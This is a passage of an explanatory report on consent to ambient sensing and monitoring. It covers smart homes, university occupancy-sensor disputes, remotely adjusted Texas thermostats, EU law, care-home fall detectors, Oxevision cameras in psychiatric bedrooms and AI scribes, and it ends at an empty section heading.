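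Software design contributes to the imbalance. *KRATOS* (2019), which proposes an access-control system for homes with several users, found that most platforms of the time gave a person either full control or none. It reviews earlier studies, including one of 425 smart-home users, in which people suggested giving household members different permissions.

However, people may not use better permissions even when they have them. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020) summarises interviews by Zeng and Roesner, whose participants wanted limits on who could change the configuration or control devices in private rooms. But trust, respect, a lack of concern and a wish for convenience made people less likely to use such limits.

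Over time, one person's settings can become the household's rules. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of energy use and family life, describes how a preference built into a schedule comes to look like a joint decision and lasts like one. The others then depend on the person who set it to change it. The paper recommends that families keep such settings visible and open to challenge, including by children, and describes arguing about them as a normal way for a family to revise its values.

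That advice suits families whose members can argue safely. An abusive partner who holds the account can check when the other person came home, watch them through a camera, or reverse every thermostat change from another town. The victim may not be able to tell this interference from a fault. The partner keeps this access after a separation if the account stays open. Designers also have to be careful with notifications, because telling every account holder that someone has withdrawn consent could put that person in danger.

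Landlords can hold similar powers. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020) worried about owners who administer devices in homes where other people live. Some owners said they had to make a deliberate effort not to spy, because products such as smart speakers kept everyone's requests in one log, so an owner checking their own request would see everyone else's too.

### The Mites sensors at Carnegie Mellon

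When computer science staff and students at Carnegie Mellon University moved into a new building in the summer of 2020, they found sensors the size of light switches on the walls and ceilings, including some in private offices. The sensors, called Mites, were part of a research project on smart buildings led by Yuvraj Agarwal and could measure twelve types of data, including motion and sound. *Mites* (2023), the researchers' paper, reports 314 devices in a five-storey building.

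*Inside the Bitter Campus Privacy Battle Over Smart Building Sensors*, a Slashdot excerpt of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the dispute that followed. Agarwal told a town hall meeting in April 2021 that the aim was a safe, secure and easy-to-use network of sensors. David Widder, a doctoral student, objected to an employer installing networked sensors in people's offices without asking first. The team put up signs and later added a code linking to a 20-page list of questions and answers. Some visitors said the signs were easy to miss and hard to understand.

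The two sides were partly arguing about different things. According to a description quoted by a Slashdot reader, each device reduces its raw readings to summary statistics that nobody can turn back into the original sound. That lowers the risk of eavesdropping but doesn't address Widder's wish to be asked for his consent.

Other readers defended the sensors, saying that energy codes already require occupancy sensors in many buildings. One pointed out that a sensor in a shared room usually doesn't reveal who is there, but a sensor in one person's office does, because everyone knows whose office it is.

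By April 2023, the dispute had led to accusations of bullying, vandalism, misinformation and retaliation, but no agreement. The researchers had hoped their process would be a model for smaller universities. Asking people before installing the devices would have caused less trouble, at least in the private offices, where each device had one obvious person to ask.

### The under-desk sensors at Northeastern

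Northeastern University in Boston had a similar dispute in 2022 that ended within two weeks. Silverman's *NU administration removes occupancy sensors in ISEC* gives the fullest chronology. On 16 September, David Luzzi, the senior vice provost for research, emailed faculty in a research building about a study of how people used their desks. Heat sensors were installed under the desks on the night of 26 September. Graduate students said nobody had told them.

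Luzzi promised in an email that the sensors would not collect anyone's identity. But the desks were assigned, so each desk's readings were about a known person. The building housed the university's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute, whose members study the weaknesses of such devices. Xenia Dragon, a doctoral student, set up a radio and within hours was receiving unencrypted messages from all the sensors.

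More than 250 people signed an open letter, and a professor suggested pausing the study to compare the sensors with other sources, such as door-lock logs. Those logs would also have identified people, so part of the objection must have been to how the university handled the study. Meanwhile, students on the sixth floor pulled the sensors off the desks, left them on a kitchen table and later used some to spell out "NO!"

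The university had also skipped review by its research ethics board. Motherboard's *'NO': Grad Students Analyze, Hack, and Remove Under-Desk Surveillance Devices* reports that Luzzi told a meeting he had submitted the study to the board, but when a faculty member said the board had received nothing, he admitted he had not. One of the students recounts that Luzzi had argued no review was necessary because the devices detected any heat source, not humans in particular. In *It's Not Science, Just Surveillance (and it's Under Your Desk)*, von Hippel (2022) questioned what the devices would detect besides humans.

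On 6 October, hours after a hostile town hall meeting, Luzzi announced that the university would remove the sensors. The provost wrote two days later that it would not reinstall them. (Von Hippel gives 6 October as the date of installation, which doesn't fit the emails.)

The students won because they could organise and some could intercept radio messages. Von Hippel credits the large number of union members in computer science. Most office workers have neither advantage, so the case is poor evidence that people can generally get rid of sensors they never agreed to.

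Other universities have offered an opt-out that few people can use. At the University of California, San Diego, sensors estimate how crowded a place is from the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals of phones and laptops. *UC San Diego's expanded on-campus surveillance raises privacy and retaliation concerns* (Tan, 2023) reports that students first received official notice more than a week after the sensors went into research buildings. To opt out, they had to turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and one student pointed out that he couldn't work without the internet. UC Merced gives the same advice about its programme, which began in September 2025, and warns that following it may limit access to some university resources.

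### Agreeing to a thermostat programme through a sweepstake

In June 2021, the operator of the Texas electricity grid asked people to use less power, and some residents found their homes getting hotter although nobody had touched the thermostat. Click2Houston's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reports that Karen Rogers's daughter noticed the setting going up in their Galveston home. Rogers then found a log entry showing that the utility had started a "saving event". Near Houston, Brandon English came home to a house at nearly 80°F, where his wife and young children had been napping. 96.5 The Rock's *Someone Is Controlling Texan's Smart Thermostats Remotely* reports that one of the children was three months old.

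The customers had given permission by joining an EnergyHub programme through the maker of their thermostat, according to FOX 4's *Some smart thermostats adjusted remotely during ERCOT's call for conservation*. In return, each event entered them in a sweepstake with a grand prize of up to $5,000 towards their electricity bill. EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions* for one brand of thermostat required customers to apply before taking part.

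On paper, this meets all three conditions of consent. The terms described the adjustments, joining was voluntary, and EnergyHub's *Power Savers Texas FAQ*, written for a later version of the programme, says people can opt out at any time. Control also didn't extend to thermostats in general. PolitiFact reports that Austin Energy, which has its own programme, can control only the devices of customers who have joined, about 33,000 of its 478,000 residential customers, or 7%.

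The surprise probably had several causes. Events took place only between June and September, so someone who signed up in the autumn could wait eight months for the first one. The programme also had at least three names, and a customer who joined "Rush Hour Rewards" might not connect it with "Smart Savers Texas". The person taking a nap may also not have been the one who signed up.

A sweepstake also draws attention to the prize and away from what the customer gives up. With one $5,000 prize and a hypothetical 50,000 thermostats taking part in an event, each entry would be worth ten cents. Few people would let a company adjust their air conditioning if it offered them ten cents.

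TXU Energy's *Smart Energy Savings* describes a clearer arrangement, in which customers get a fixed reward, such as $50 in gift cards, and the app posts an alert when an event starts. The thermostat should show the alert too, for people without the app. Consent also depends on the company keeping to its terms during the event. In Colorado, Xcel's lockout broke the promise on its enrolment page.

### What European law requires

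The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, includes duties on human oversight and on informing people. The EU has postponed the oversight duties, but most of the duties to inform people now apply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Duty | Ambient systems it reaches | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Voice assistants and other systems that people interact with directly | 2 August 2026 |
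| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Cameras or microphones that sort people or infer their feelings | 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | For example, software that monitors and evaluates workers | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI built into regulated products | For example, some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

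EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the two later dates, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the postponed duties in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the oversight requirement and an employer's duty to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, so both are postponed.

Thermostats, blinds and lights are generally not high-risk systems, so the oversight duty will not apply to them even in 2028. Desk sensors that only count occupied desks would probably not be covered either, unless a manager used the counts to judge people's attendance. Where the duty applies, the Act requires a design that lets the people assigned to oversee the system understand its limits, reverse its output and stop it. The employer assigns those people, so the worker being monitored may get no control.

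The duty to inform may not cover a motion sensor that turns down the heating, because the sensor communicates with nobody and so arguably does not "interact directly" with the guest it detects. A householder who uses AI for personal purposes has no duties under the Act towards that guest.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers more ambient systems because it applies to personal data whether or not AI is involved. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Employees can rarely give free consent to their employer, because the employer has more power.

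Employers can often still install sensors on a legal basis other than consent, such as their legitimate interests, if they weigh those interests against the workers'. They must tell people what they collect, and workers can object. If Northeastern had been in the EU, the readings from assigned desks would have counted as personal data, and telling only the faculty would not have been enough. But the university might not have needed the students' consent.

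The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This would cover cutting someone's pay based on desk sensor readings, but not lowering a blind.

EU data protection law exempts purely personal or household activities, so a host doesn't have to give dinner guests a privacy notice about a smart speaker. The exemption does not cover the company that processes the recordings. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that it also does not cover a home camera that films a public street. A camera that watches a paid cleaner is a less clear case, but monitoring an employee is difficult to describe as purely household activity.

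### Recording conversations in the United States

US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent.

Suppose two guests are talking in the kitchen while the host is upstairs, and the host's device records them. The host's consent does not satisfy even the federal rule, because the host isn't part of the conversation. However, the federal ban covers only intentional interception, so it is a weak remedy when a smart speaker activates by accident.

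These rules protect what people say, so they don't cover a heat sensor under a desk, and it is doubtful whether they cover a device like the Mites that keeps only statistics about sound.

### Notices, guest modes and switches

A notice at the door is the cheapest remedy, but what happened at Carnegie Mellon shows how it can fail. A useful notice would fit on a postcard and state what the sensors detect, who receives the readings, and how to turn the sensors off or whom to call. Even a perfect notice only provides information, so a cleaner who reads it must still accept the camera or lose the day's wages.

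*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found that the apps it examined largely ignored bystanders. It proposes guest modes that ask people to opt in before the system collects their data, let bystanders such as domestic workers manage some of that data, and show the active settings to everyone present. The guest access on some smart locks only lets a visitor open the door until a set time and doesn't limit what the lock records. A guest mode's main weakness is that the host has to remember to turn it on. A calendar entry or an unfamiliar voice could trigger it automatically, but to recognise an unfamiliar voice, the system would have to listen to the guest before guest mode was on.

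Asking everyone in a home to consent again after every update would produce too many requests. A household of four with 20 devices, each updated every two months, would get 480 a year. People would soon approve them unread, as they do with an AI agent's requests for permission, so the company's record of their consent would mean very little.

This is a good argument against frequent requests, but it doesn't justify asking only once. The Texas customers got one request, and many apparently forgot it. A better rule is to ask again only when an update adds a new kind of data, a new recipient or a new kind of action. A company would therefore ask before sending a sensor's readings to ten more platforms, but not before installing a more accurate wake-word detector. If nobody answers, the new function should stay off. The company could check whether the agreement is meaningful by calling 100 customers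 a month later and asking what they had agreed to.

People can use a physical switch or camera shutter whenever they want, without an account or repeated consent requests. It is also easier to trust than an app setting, particularly for anyone whose device has activated while its listening features were supposedly off. A guest can see that a shutter is closed. But it may be unclear who is allowed to use a switch in a corridor, and a domestic worker who closes an employer's camera may have to explain why.

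Where refusal isn't realistic, collecting less data may protect people more than asking them to agree. The University of Notre Dame's *Campus Space Study FAQs* states that the university's occupancy sensors report by zone or floor and do not monitor individual offices. Reporting this way would have removed much of the objection at Northeastern. But a count of one on a Sunday evening still identifies someone if only one person works there on Sundays.

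## Responding to monitoring systems in care homes and hospital wards

Care home staff need to know which resident has fallen, so their sensors have to monitor one identifiable person, often in bed, who may be unable to agree to the monitoring or stop it. Counting people by floor can protect office workers' privacy because the employer only needs to know how full the building is, but a count would not show care home staff who needs help.

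### How a signal becomes an alert

A wearable fall detector measures acceleration, and its software detects patterns such as a sharp impact followed by stillness. Some detectors also measure air pressure, which rises slightly as the wearer drops towards the floor. A bed sensor measures weight and raises an alert when it shifts or disappears. An acoustic monitor alerts staff when a sound in the room passes a set loudness, or when software classifies it as a cry or a thud. Camera systems locate people in the image, and some also estimate pulse and breathing rate.

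All of these designs trade speed against false alerts. *Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System*, a large hospital study, notes that pressure sensors commonly send their alarm after the patient has already left the bed. Some wait about two seconds after a change in pressure to avoid false alarms, which leaves staff even less time. The mattress in this study sent separate signals when the patient sat up, moved to the edge of the bed, and got out. Staff decided whether to receive the early signals for each patient, depending on the risk of a fall and the help available from family. Early signals give nurses more time to arrive but cause more false alerts, because many people sit up without intending to leave the bed.

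| System | What staff can do | What the monitored person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable fall detector | Silence an alert or leave it unanswered | Take it off |
| Bed sensor | The same, and sometimes choose which stages to receive | Get up anyway, which sets off the alert |
| Acoustic monitor | The same, and sometimes change the loudness threshold | Keep quiet |
| Bedroom camera | Mute alerts or switch off the monitoring | Ask staff to switch it off, or sleep elsewhere |

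*Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports that some patients on psychiatric wards slept in the bathroom or corridor to avoid the camera.

A nurse who wrongly silences an alert puts the patient at risk, while a patient who refuses monitoring mainly risks their own safety. Yet the patient may need a meeting to refuse monitoring, even though the nurse can usually silence an alert with one tap.

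### One true alert in 38

A hypothetical care home has 50 residents and 75 falls a year. Its detector catches 95% of falls and raises one false alert per resident per week.

True alerts: 75 × 0.95 ≈ 71 a year

False alerts: 50 × 52 = 2,600 a year

About one alert in 38 therefore signals a real fall. Seven or so alerts a day is not a heavy workload, but if 15 carers share them equally, each answers 178 a year and finds a fall fewer than five times.

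A more sensitive detector would barely raise the share of alerts that are true. Catching every fall would raise it to one in 36, while halving the false alerts would raise it to one in 19. For half of all alerts to be true, each resident could set off a false one only about once every eight months.

*Robots in Nursing Homes* cites an average of 1.7 falls per nursing home resident a year, or 85 in a home of 50. Between 66% and 75% of falls happen in the resident's own room, so sensors fixed in those rooms could catch at most 56 to 64 of the 85. With these figures and the other assumptions unchanged, the share of true alerts drops to between one in 44 and one in 50.

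False-alert rates vary far more. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 review, found that detectors caught 19% to 100% of falls. Their specificity, the share of harmless events they correctly ignored, ranged from 0.3% to 99.5%. Assuming each resident sits, lies down or bends 40 times a day, even a detector with 99.5% specificity would produce one false alert per resident every five days. At the measured fall rates, about one alert in 60 to 70 would then be for a real fall. The original assumption of one false alert a week is slightly more optimistic than the review's best result implies.

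Pressure sensors often catch more than 90% of events but have false-positive rates of 30–40%. If someone shifts about in bed ten times a night without getting up, the sensor would give three or four false alerts. A home with sensors on all 50 beds would get 150 to 200 a night. Few homes would tolerate that for long, so they presumably fit fewer sensors, make them less sensitive, or stop answering the alerts.

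Laboratory results can look much better than this. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* describes a test in which a device correctly classified all 35 simulated falls and all 70 harmless movements. Even with no errors in 70 harmless movements, the true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 4%, which would mean more than one false alert per resident per day if each resident made 40 such movements daily. The test was also limited because it involved only seven people, and they were acting.

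### What staff do with the alerts

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to answer alarms more slowly, or not at all, when most of them turn out to be false. It reduces the protection that even an excellent detector provides. In an example with invented response rates, if a detector catches 95% of falls but staff respond promptly to only 60% of its alerts, residents get prompt help after 57% of falls. If another detector catches only 80% of falls but staff respond promptly to 90% of its alerts, residents get prompt help after 72% of falls. A buyer who compared only the detection rates would choose the first detector, even though residents would get prompt help less often.

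*AI in Long-Term Care* (2026) notes that researchers commonly evaluate fall detectors on device performance alone. A detector can fail because the resident has taken it off, because the software misclassifies a movement, or because nobody responds to a correct alert in time. Hospitals could measure the last of these by comparing when the alert sounded with when someone entered the room.

Staff also use alarms for people who may not need them. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, a 2026 review, covers alarms that sound when someone gets up. In a survey of 140 managers of acute nursing units, 90% reported using these alarms, a higher share than for any other method of preventing falls. A study of 57 American hospitals found that 36% of patients had alarms, and that a unit's custom predicted alarm use better than patients' risk factors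 did. Nursing homes had alarms on between 21% and 75% of residents before they tried to cut back. In six Australian health services, alarms made up an estimated 11% of spending on fall prevention.

Routine use of fall alarms makes alarm fatigue worse. Each alarm on someone unlikely to fall adds false alerts and almost no true ones, so removing alarms from low-risk patients may protect high-risk ones. The studies that measured how much hospitals use alarms all recommended that hospitals consider using fewer.

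Another approach, proposed in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (2025), is to combine a language model with fixed rules to decide which alerts reach staff. This filter could spare carers many unnecessary trips, but nobody would see an alert that it wrongly suppressed. Evaluators would need to check a sample of the suppressed alerts against what happened in the room.

### Whether the alerts prevent falls

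According to the 2025 review, fall detection systems have not consistently reduced falls or injuries. The studies showed no statistically significant reduction in the number of falls, the fall rate or the proportion of people who fell. Some wards with the systems recorded higher fall rates than the comparison wards, which the researchers attributed to more complete recording.

This result is less surprising given that a device that recognises a fall after it has happened cannot prevent that fall. It can shorten the time someone spends on the floor, which matters a great deal to a person who cannot get up, but a count of falls doesn't measure that benefit. Better recording also biases before-and-after comparisons against the system, because staff now log falls they would previously have missed.

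Bed sensors have a better chance of preventing falls because they give earlier warning. In the hospital study of the three-stage mattress, the system was significantly associated with fewer falls. The quasi-experimental study compared care with and without the system but did not assign patients at random, so other differences in care could explain part of the result. The researchers credit the early signals and cite a pilot of similar technology with no bed-related falls in 234 patient days. The pilot adds little evidence, because at the nursing home rate of 1.7 falls a year, only about one fall of any kind would be expected in that time.

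### Oxevision in psychiatric bedrooms

The most contested of these systems is Oxevision, which puts an infrared-sensitive camera on the wall of a patient's bedroom. NSUN, a network run by people who have used mental health services, reports that half of England's mental health trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), have it. The manufacturer, Oxehealth, renamed itself and the product LIO in 2025.

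*The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review by Griffiths and colleagues, describes a video-based monitoring system that measures pulse and breathing rate at regular intervals, tracks movement, and sends alerts based on where the patient is and what they are doing. Staff can watch up to 15 seconds of video when they take a measurement or respond to an alert, though the video is blurred for alerts. Newer systems with other designs use radar and show a stick figure or a dot, according to the *Brief guide* for inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England.

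A camera that measures breathing without anyone opening the door could let patients sleep and still bring help sooner than routine checks do. In *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients*, Dewa and colleagues describe these checks in a high-secure psychiatric hospital, where staff look through the window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes. Someone who falls ill at a random moment between checks waits an average of 7.5 to 15 minutes before anyone looks in, and a glance may not reveal that anything is wrong. Physical checks can also be unsafe for staff, and waking patients to take their pulse can cause insomnia, which research has linked to agitation and aggression.

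Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* (2026) reports that the company's head of patient safety, Laura Cozens, said the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents in which patients could have come to serious harm. The system probably helped some of those patients. But the figure doesn't show how many alerts there were in total, how many incidents the system missed, or how often staff would have noticed the problem without it.

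### The campaign over consent

Stop Oxevision is a campaign whose members have experience of mental health services. Its *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* objects to hospitals monitoring every bedroom around the clock without patients' continuing informed consent or an assessment of each person's risk. Hat Porter, who represents the campaign, also criticised relying on posters to explain the camera and calling it an "optical sensor", which patients might reasonably take to mean something like a smoke alarm.

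For some patients, the monitoring may worsen the illness that brought them to hospital. A patient whose illness makes them believe they are under surveillance is correct that a camera is monitoring them. Dewa and colleagues found that patients in the high-secure hospital experienced paranoia and anxiety, which they discuss in their reply to the campaigners, *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* (Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026).

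In February 2025, NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which tells staff always to seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it, and never to apply a technology to everyone on a ward as a blanket measure. Each patient's care plan must state why the technology is used, when its use will next be reviewed and how to withdraw consent, and the patient must get a copy. If good evidence for a product is scarce, the hospital should run an independently evaluated trial before using it widely. Later that month, there was debate about whether hospitals could keep the cameras running while they worked to meet the principles. The charity Rethink Mental Illness, in an update to *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units*, called for a pause until hospitals could show that they followed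 them.

A patient's complaint led an Essex hospital trust to keep Oxevision monitoring off unless the patient gives informed consent. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the health service ombudsman required the trust to compensate the patient, known as Miss B, for failings in its use of the system. The trust considered pausing Oxevision but kept it with new controls. Novara Media's *'Creepy' Bedroom Surveillance Tech a 'Clear Legal Risk' for NHS Trusts* reports that the trust apologised to Miss B and that the UK's data protection regulator has opened an investigation into the company behind Oxevision.

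### How good the evidence of benefit is

The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into deaths among mental health patients in Essex, asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to assess the research. They reviewed 45 papers and told the inquiry in July 2026 that the research gave "limited and cautious support" for using the Oxevision monitoring system in mental health wards (Lampard Inquiry, 2026).

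| Study | Design | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2022 | One intensive care ward, 31 patients, a year before and a year after | Fewer assaults | No comparison ward |
| Wright and Singh | Two dementia wards, 12 months before and 22 months after | Fewer night-time falls and emergency visits | No comparison ward |
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2024 | Two wards with the system, plus comparison wards | 44% relative reduction in self-harm in bedrooms | Unexplained rise in the comparison wards |
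| Kekic and colleagues, 2026 | Combined incident data from six trusts | Fewer safety incidents | No formal test of whether the data were similar enough to combine |

The 44% figure needs some unpacking. On the wards with Oxevision, the rate of self-harm fell by 22%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then compared that change with the change on the other wards. If *g* is the factor by which the comparison wards' rate changed, then

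0.78 ÷ *g* = 0.56

so *g* is about 1.39. Self-harm on the comparison wards must have risen by roughly 39%. Had it stayed level, the headline would have been 22%.

Using a comparison group is good practice and, as Donnelly pointed out, the 22% fall would be more impressive if many wards without the system had got worse. But with so few wards, a handful of patients could have caused the rise. *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), an evidence summary by the regulator, the CQC, describes the evidence on self-harm as limited, but reports the 44% figure without the 22% fall.

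The manufacturer's involvement is another reason for caution. In the review by Griffiths and colleagues, eight of the nine Oxevision studies reported conflicts of interest, and the reviewers rated all eight as low quality. The ninth, the only one they rated highly, was the high-secure hospital study, which asked staff and patients about their experiences and did not measure incidents. Kekic and colleagues' 2026 analysis extends a 2023 paper that a journal retracted because its conflict-of-interest section did not mention that some authors worked for Oxehealth. Those authors had listed the company as their affiliation, but the journal hid affiliations from peer reviewers. The first author disagreed with the retraction.

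Donnelly told the inquiry that company involvement is common in drug trials and does not make a study wrong. Drug trials also have safeguards, such as publishing the analysis plan beforehand and having someone analyse the results without knowing which group is which. Hospitals could test Oxevision in a similar way by choosing at random which wards get it first. Oxevision may be useful even though the evidence for it is weak, but after years of use in half the country's trusts, it is fair to expect better evidence than before-and-after studies.

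### Fewer checks in person

All four economic evaluations that the statisticians reviewed found savings and had declared conflicts of interest. In one, most of the saving came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with a single patient. The model assumed a 20% cut in those hours on acute adult wards, based on a result that was not statistically significant. The dementia ward study reported a 71% fall in observation hours, but its researchers did not analyse the figure further because the ward had changed its observation policy during the same period.

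Monitoring systems are hard to justify by savings in staff time, because NHS England's guidance rules out technologies that hospitals introduce specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients. The CQC likewise tells inspectors that cutting staff numbers should not be the aim. The *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* of RDaSH, a trust in northern England, states that in-person observation remains the standard.

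Less observation by staff doesn't always mean worse care. A stranger sitting by the bed all night can also be intrusive, and Donnelly pointed out that patients might sleep better without interruptions. NHS England accepts technology that frees up time if staff then spend that time with patients. To check whether they do, a hospital would have to record the hours staff spend on conversation and activities as well as on observation. If observation hours fell but conversation and activity hours didn't rise, the camera would have replaced time with staff.

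### Two deaths in Essex

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in the care of the Essex trust. The BBC's *Mental health failings cited in NHS 10-year plan* reports that an inquest jury concluded that "poorly administered observations" contributed to her death, and that the trust apologised to her family. Nina Ali, whose law firm represents the family, says staff muted Oxevision alerts and left Elise alone for nearly 30 minutes.

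Sophie Alderman, 27, died in a hospital in the same county in August 2022, also under Oxevision monitoring. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says there was no clear record that Sophie had understood or consented to the camera. She also says the camera contributed to Sophie's paranoia and its alerts failed to protect her.

The jury's finding in Elise's case concerns observations and does not establish that staff checked less because they had a camera. Campaigners argue that they did, and this claim would matter most for other hospitals. On Ali's account, the system raised alerts and people wrongly overrode them, so better detection would not have helped. It might have helped if mutes expired after a minute or two and unanswered alerts passed to a second member of staff. However, escalation adds to the number of alarms staff must handle, so a ward would have to reserve it for a few kinds of alert that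 are usually true.

On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families urged the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision cameras across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* reports that the chair, Kate Lampard, had said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients. Suspension also has risks if a ward has come to depend on the alerts. In December 2025, the campaign's lawyers had asked the inquiry to recommend that the Essex trust take immediate steps to "safely halt" the use of Oxevision in bedrooms within three months, which would leave some time to replace the alerts with in-person checks.

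### Consent when a person has dementia

When someone's memory is failing, it is hard to ensure that they know about the monitoring, are free to refuse it and can withdraw later. About half of nursing home residents have moderate to severe cognitive impairment, though some of them may still be able to decide about a sensor.

In England and Wales, the law presumes that an adult has *capacity*, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks it if an impairment of the mind or brain prevents them from understanding the relevant information, remembering it long enough to decide, weighing it up, or communicating a choice. A woman who can no longer manage her savings may still understand that a mat by her bed will call a nurse when she stands on it. If she understands this in the morning but not at night, staff should ask her about the mat in the morning.

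If a patient lacks capacity, NHS England's guidance directs staff to someone with legal authority to decide for the patient. For an adult, that means a court-appointed deputy or someone with a suitable lasting power of attorney. Being a relative alone is not enough. If nobody has that authority, staff make a best-interests decision, consulting the family, carers or an advocate, and record how they reached it. They must ask the patient again if capacity returns.

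A resident's own reaction still matters after a substitute has agreed to monitoring on her behalf. *Assent* is a person's willingness to go along with something they cannot legally consent to, and they can withhold it without words. Someone who takes off a fall detector every morning may be refusing it in the only way she can. Staff are likely to record this as a compliance problem and put the detector back on, but they would do better to treat it as an override and look for the reason. If the strap itches, a different one may solve the problem. If she objects to wearing anything on her wrist, a floor mat or an extra visit at night may suit her better, even if it detects fewer falls.

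The people deciding for a resident need not always defer to her objection to monitoring. If she has broken a hip twice and can't remember either fall, they may reasonably keep a bed sensor. A bedroom camera would need a stronger justification because it captures much more than the moment she gets up. The people deciding also have their own interests. The mother has to live with the sensor, but it may also help a son who lives far away sleep better.

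### Consent when a person is detained

A patient detained under the Mental Health Act may still have the capacity to refuse a camera. In its guidance, NHS England tells staff to seek consent and makes no general exception for detained patients. In its looser guide, the CQC expects hospitals to follow the Act's code of practice and consider patients' views when they are detained, and it mentions consent or a best-interests assessment for "other cases". A detained patient's objection could therefore count as a refusal of consent under NHS England's guidance but only as a view to consider under the CQC's.

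Patients on a locked ward may find it hard to use even a formal right to refuse. The staff who ask for consent to the camera also influence decisions about leave and discharge, so a patient may agree in order to seem cooperative. Refusing may also mean losing sleep, if staff instead check on the patient by shining a torch through the door every 15 minutes.

Essex's opt-in rule is an improvement because silence no longer counts as agreement, but patients still cannot inspect the camera on the wall. A visible shutter would let them see for themselves whether the camera is off, as it does for a guest in someone's home, so they would not have to take the hospital's word for it on ordinary nights. In an emergency, staff could open the shutter and tell the patient why.

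A ward can check whether patients are really free to refuse monitoring by tracking what happens to those who do. It could compare their checks at night, their leave and their length of stay with those of similar patients who agreed, and have an independent advocate ask both groups what they thought would happen if they said no. The advocate should start with any ward where nobody has ever refused.

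## Checking records drafted by listening software in medical consultations

Software that listens to consultations and drafts the medical record, often called an AI scribe, is a borderline case of an ambient AI system. The doctor starts it, usually in a phone app, whereas a bedroom camera on a psychiatric ward monitors patients all night without anyone asking it to. But the software selects what goes into the draft, and the patient it writes about is a bystander who did not ask for the recording.

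### From conversation to signed note

Suppose a patient mentions that her husband takes a tablet for anxiety. The app records the audio, and speech recognition turns it into a transcript, perhaps mishearing the drug's name. A language model then picks out what seems clinically relevant and drafts a note under headings such as "history of present illness" and "assessment and plan". The model may mistakenly list the tablet as the patient's own medication. The clinician edits and signs the draft, and other clinicians can then rely on it.

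A perfect transcript can still lead to a poor note. A transcript only has to match what people said, but the 2026 review *For the record* points out that drafting a note also takes judgment about what to leave out.

### What the trials measured

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two AI scribes or continue their usual practice for two months. Compared with the control group, physicians using the Nabla scribe cut their note-writing time by 9.5%, and those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Both scribe groups also improved by nearly three points relative to the control group on a 10-to-50 scale covering burnout and working conditions. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect per recorded visit may be larger.

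The other trial took place at the University of Wisconsin between August 2024 and March 2025. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 practitioners were randomly assigned to receive a scribe made by Abridge in one of three waves. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the scribe saved 30 minutes of documentation a day. When the researchers left out the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the saving was about 20 minutes.

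Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so their hopes for it may explain part of the improvement in burnout. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger study, without randomisation, in which more than 1,800 users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation than comparable colleagues, with no significant difference in after-hours work. The study's senior author thought this saving was unlikely to account fully for the lower burnout found in earlier research.

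The trials provide less evidence about the notes themselves. Physicians in the first trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". In Wisconsin, a language model scored 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. A few of the notes could still be dangerous despite these high averages.

AI scribes did less well in a direct comparison with clinicians. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who did not know who had written each note preferred the clinicians' notes in all five cases. The Hospitalist reports that, for a patient with back pain, the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes 20.3.

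The recordings were difficult to work from. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and another had speakers wearing masks. The clinicians also wrote their notes without a patient to examine, so these notes may have been better than the ones they write on a busy day.

### What the drafts get wrong

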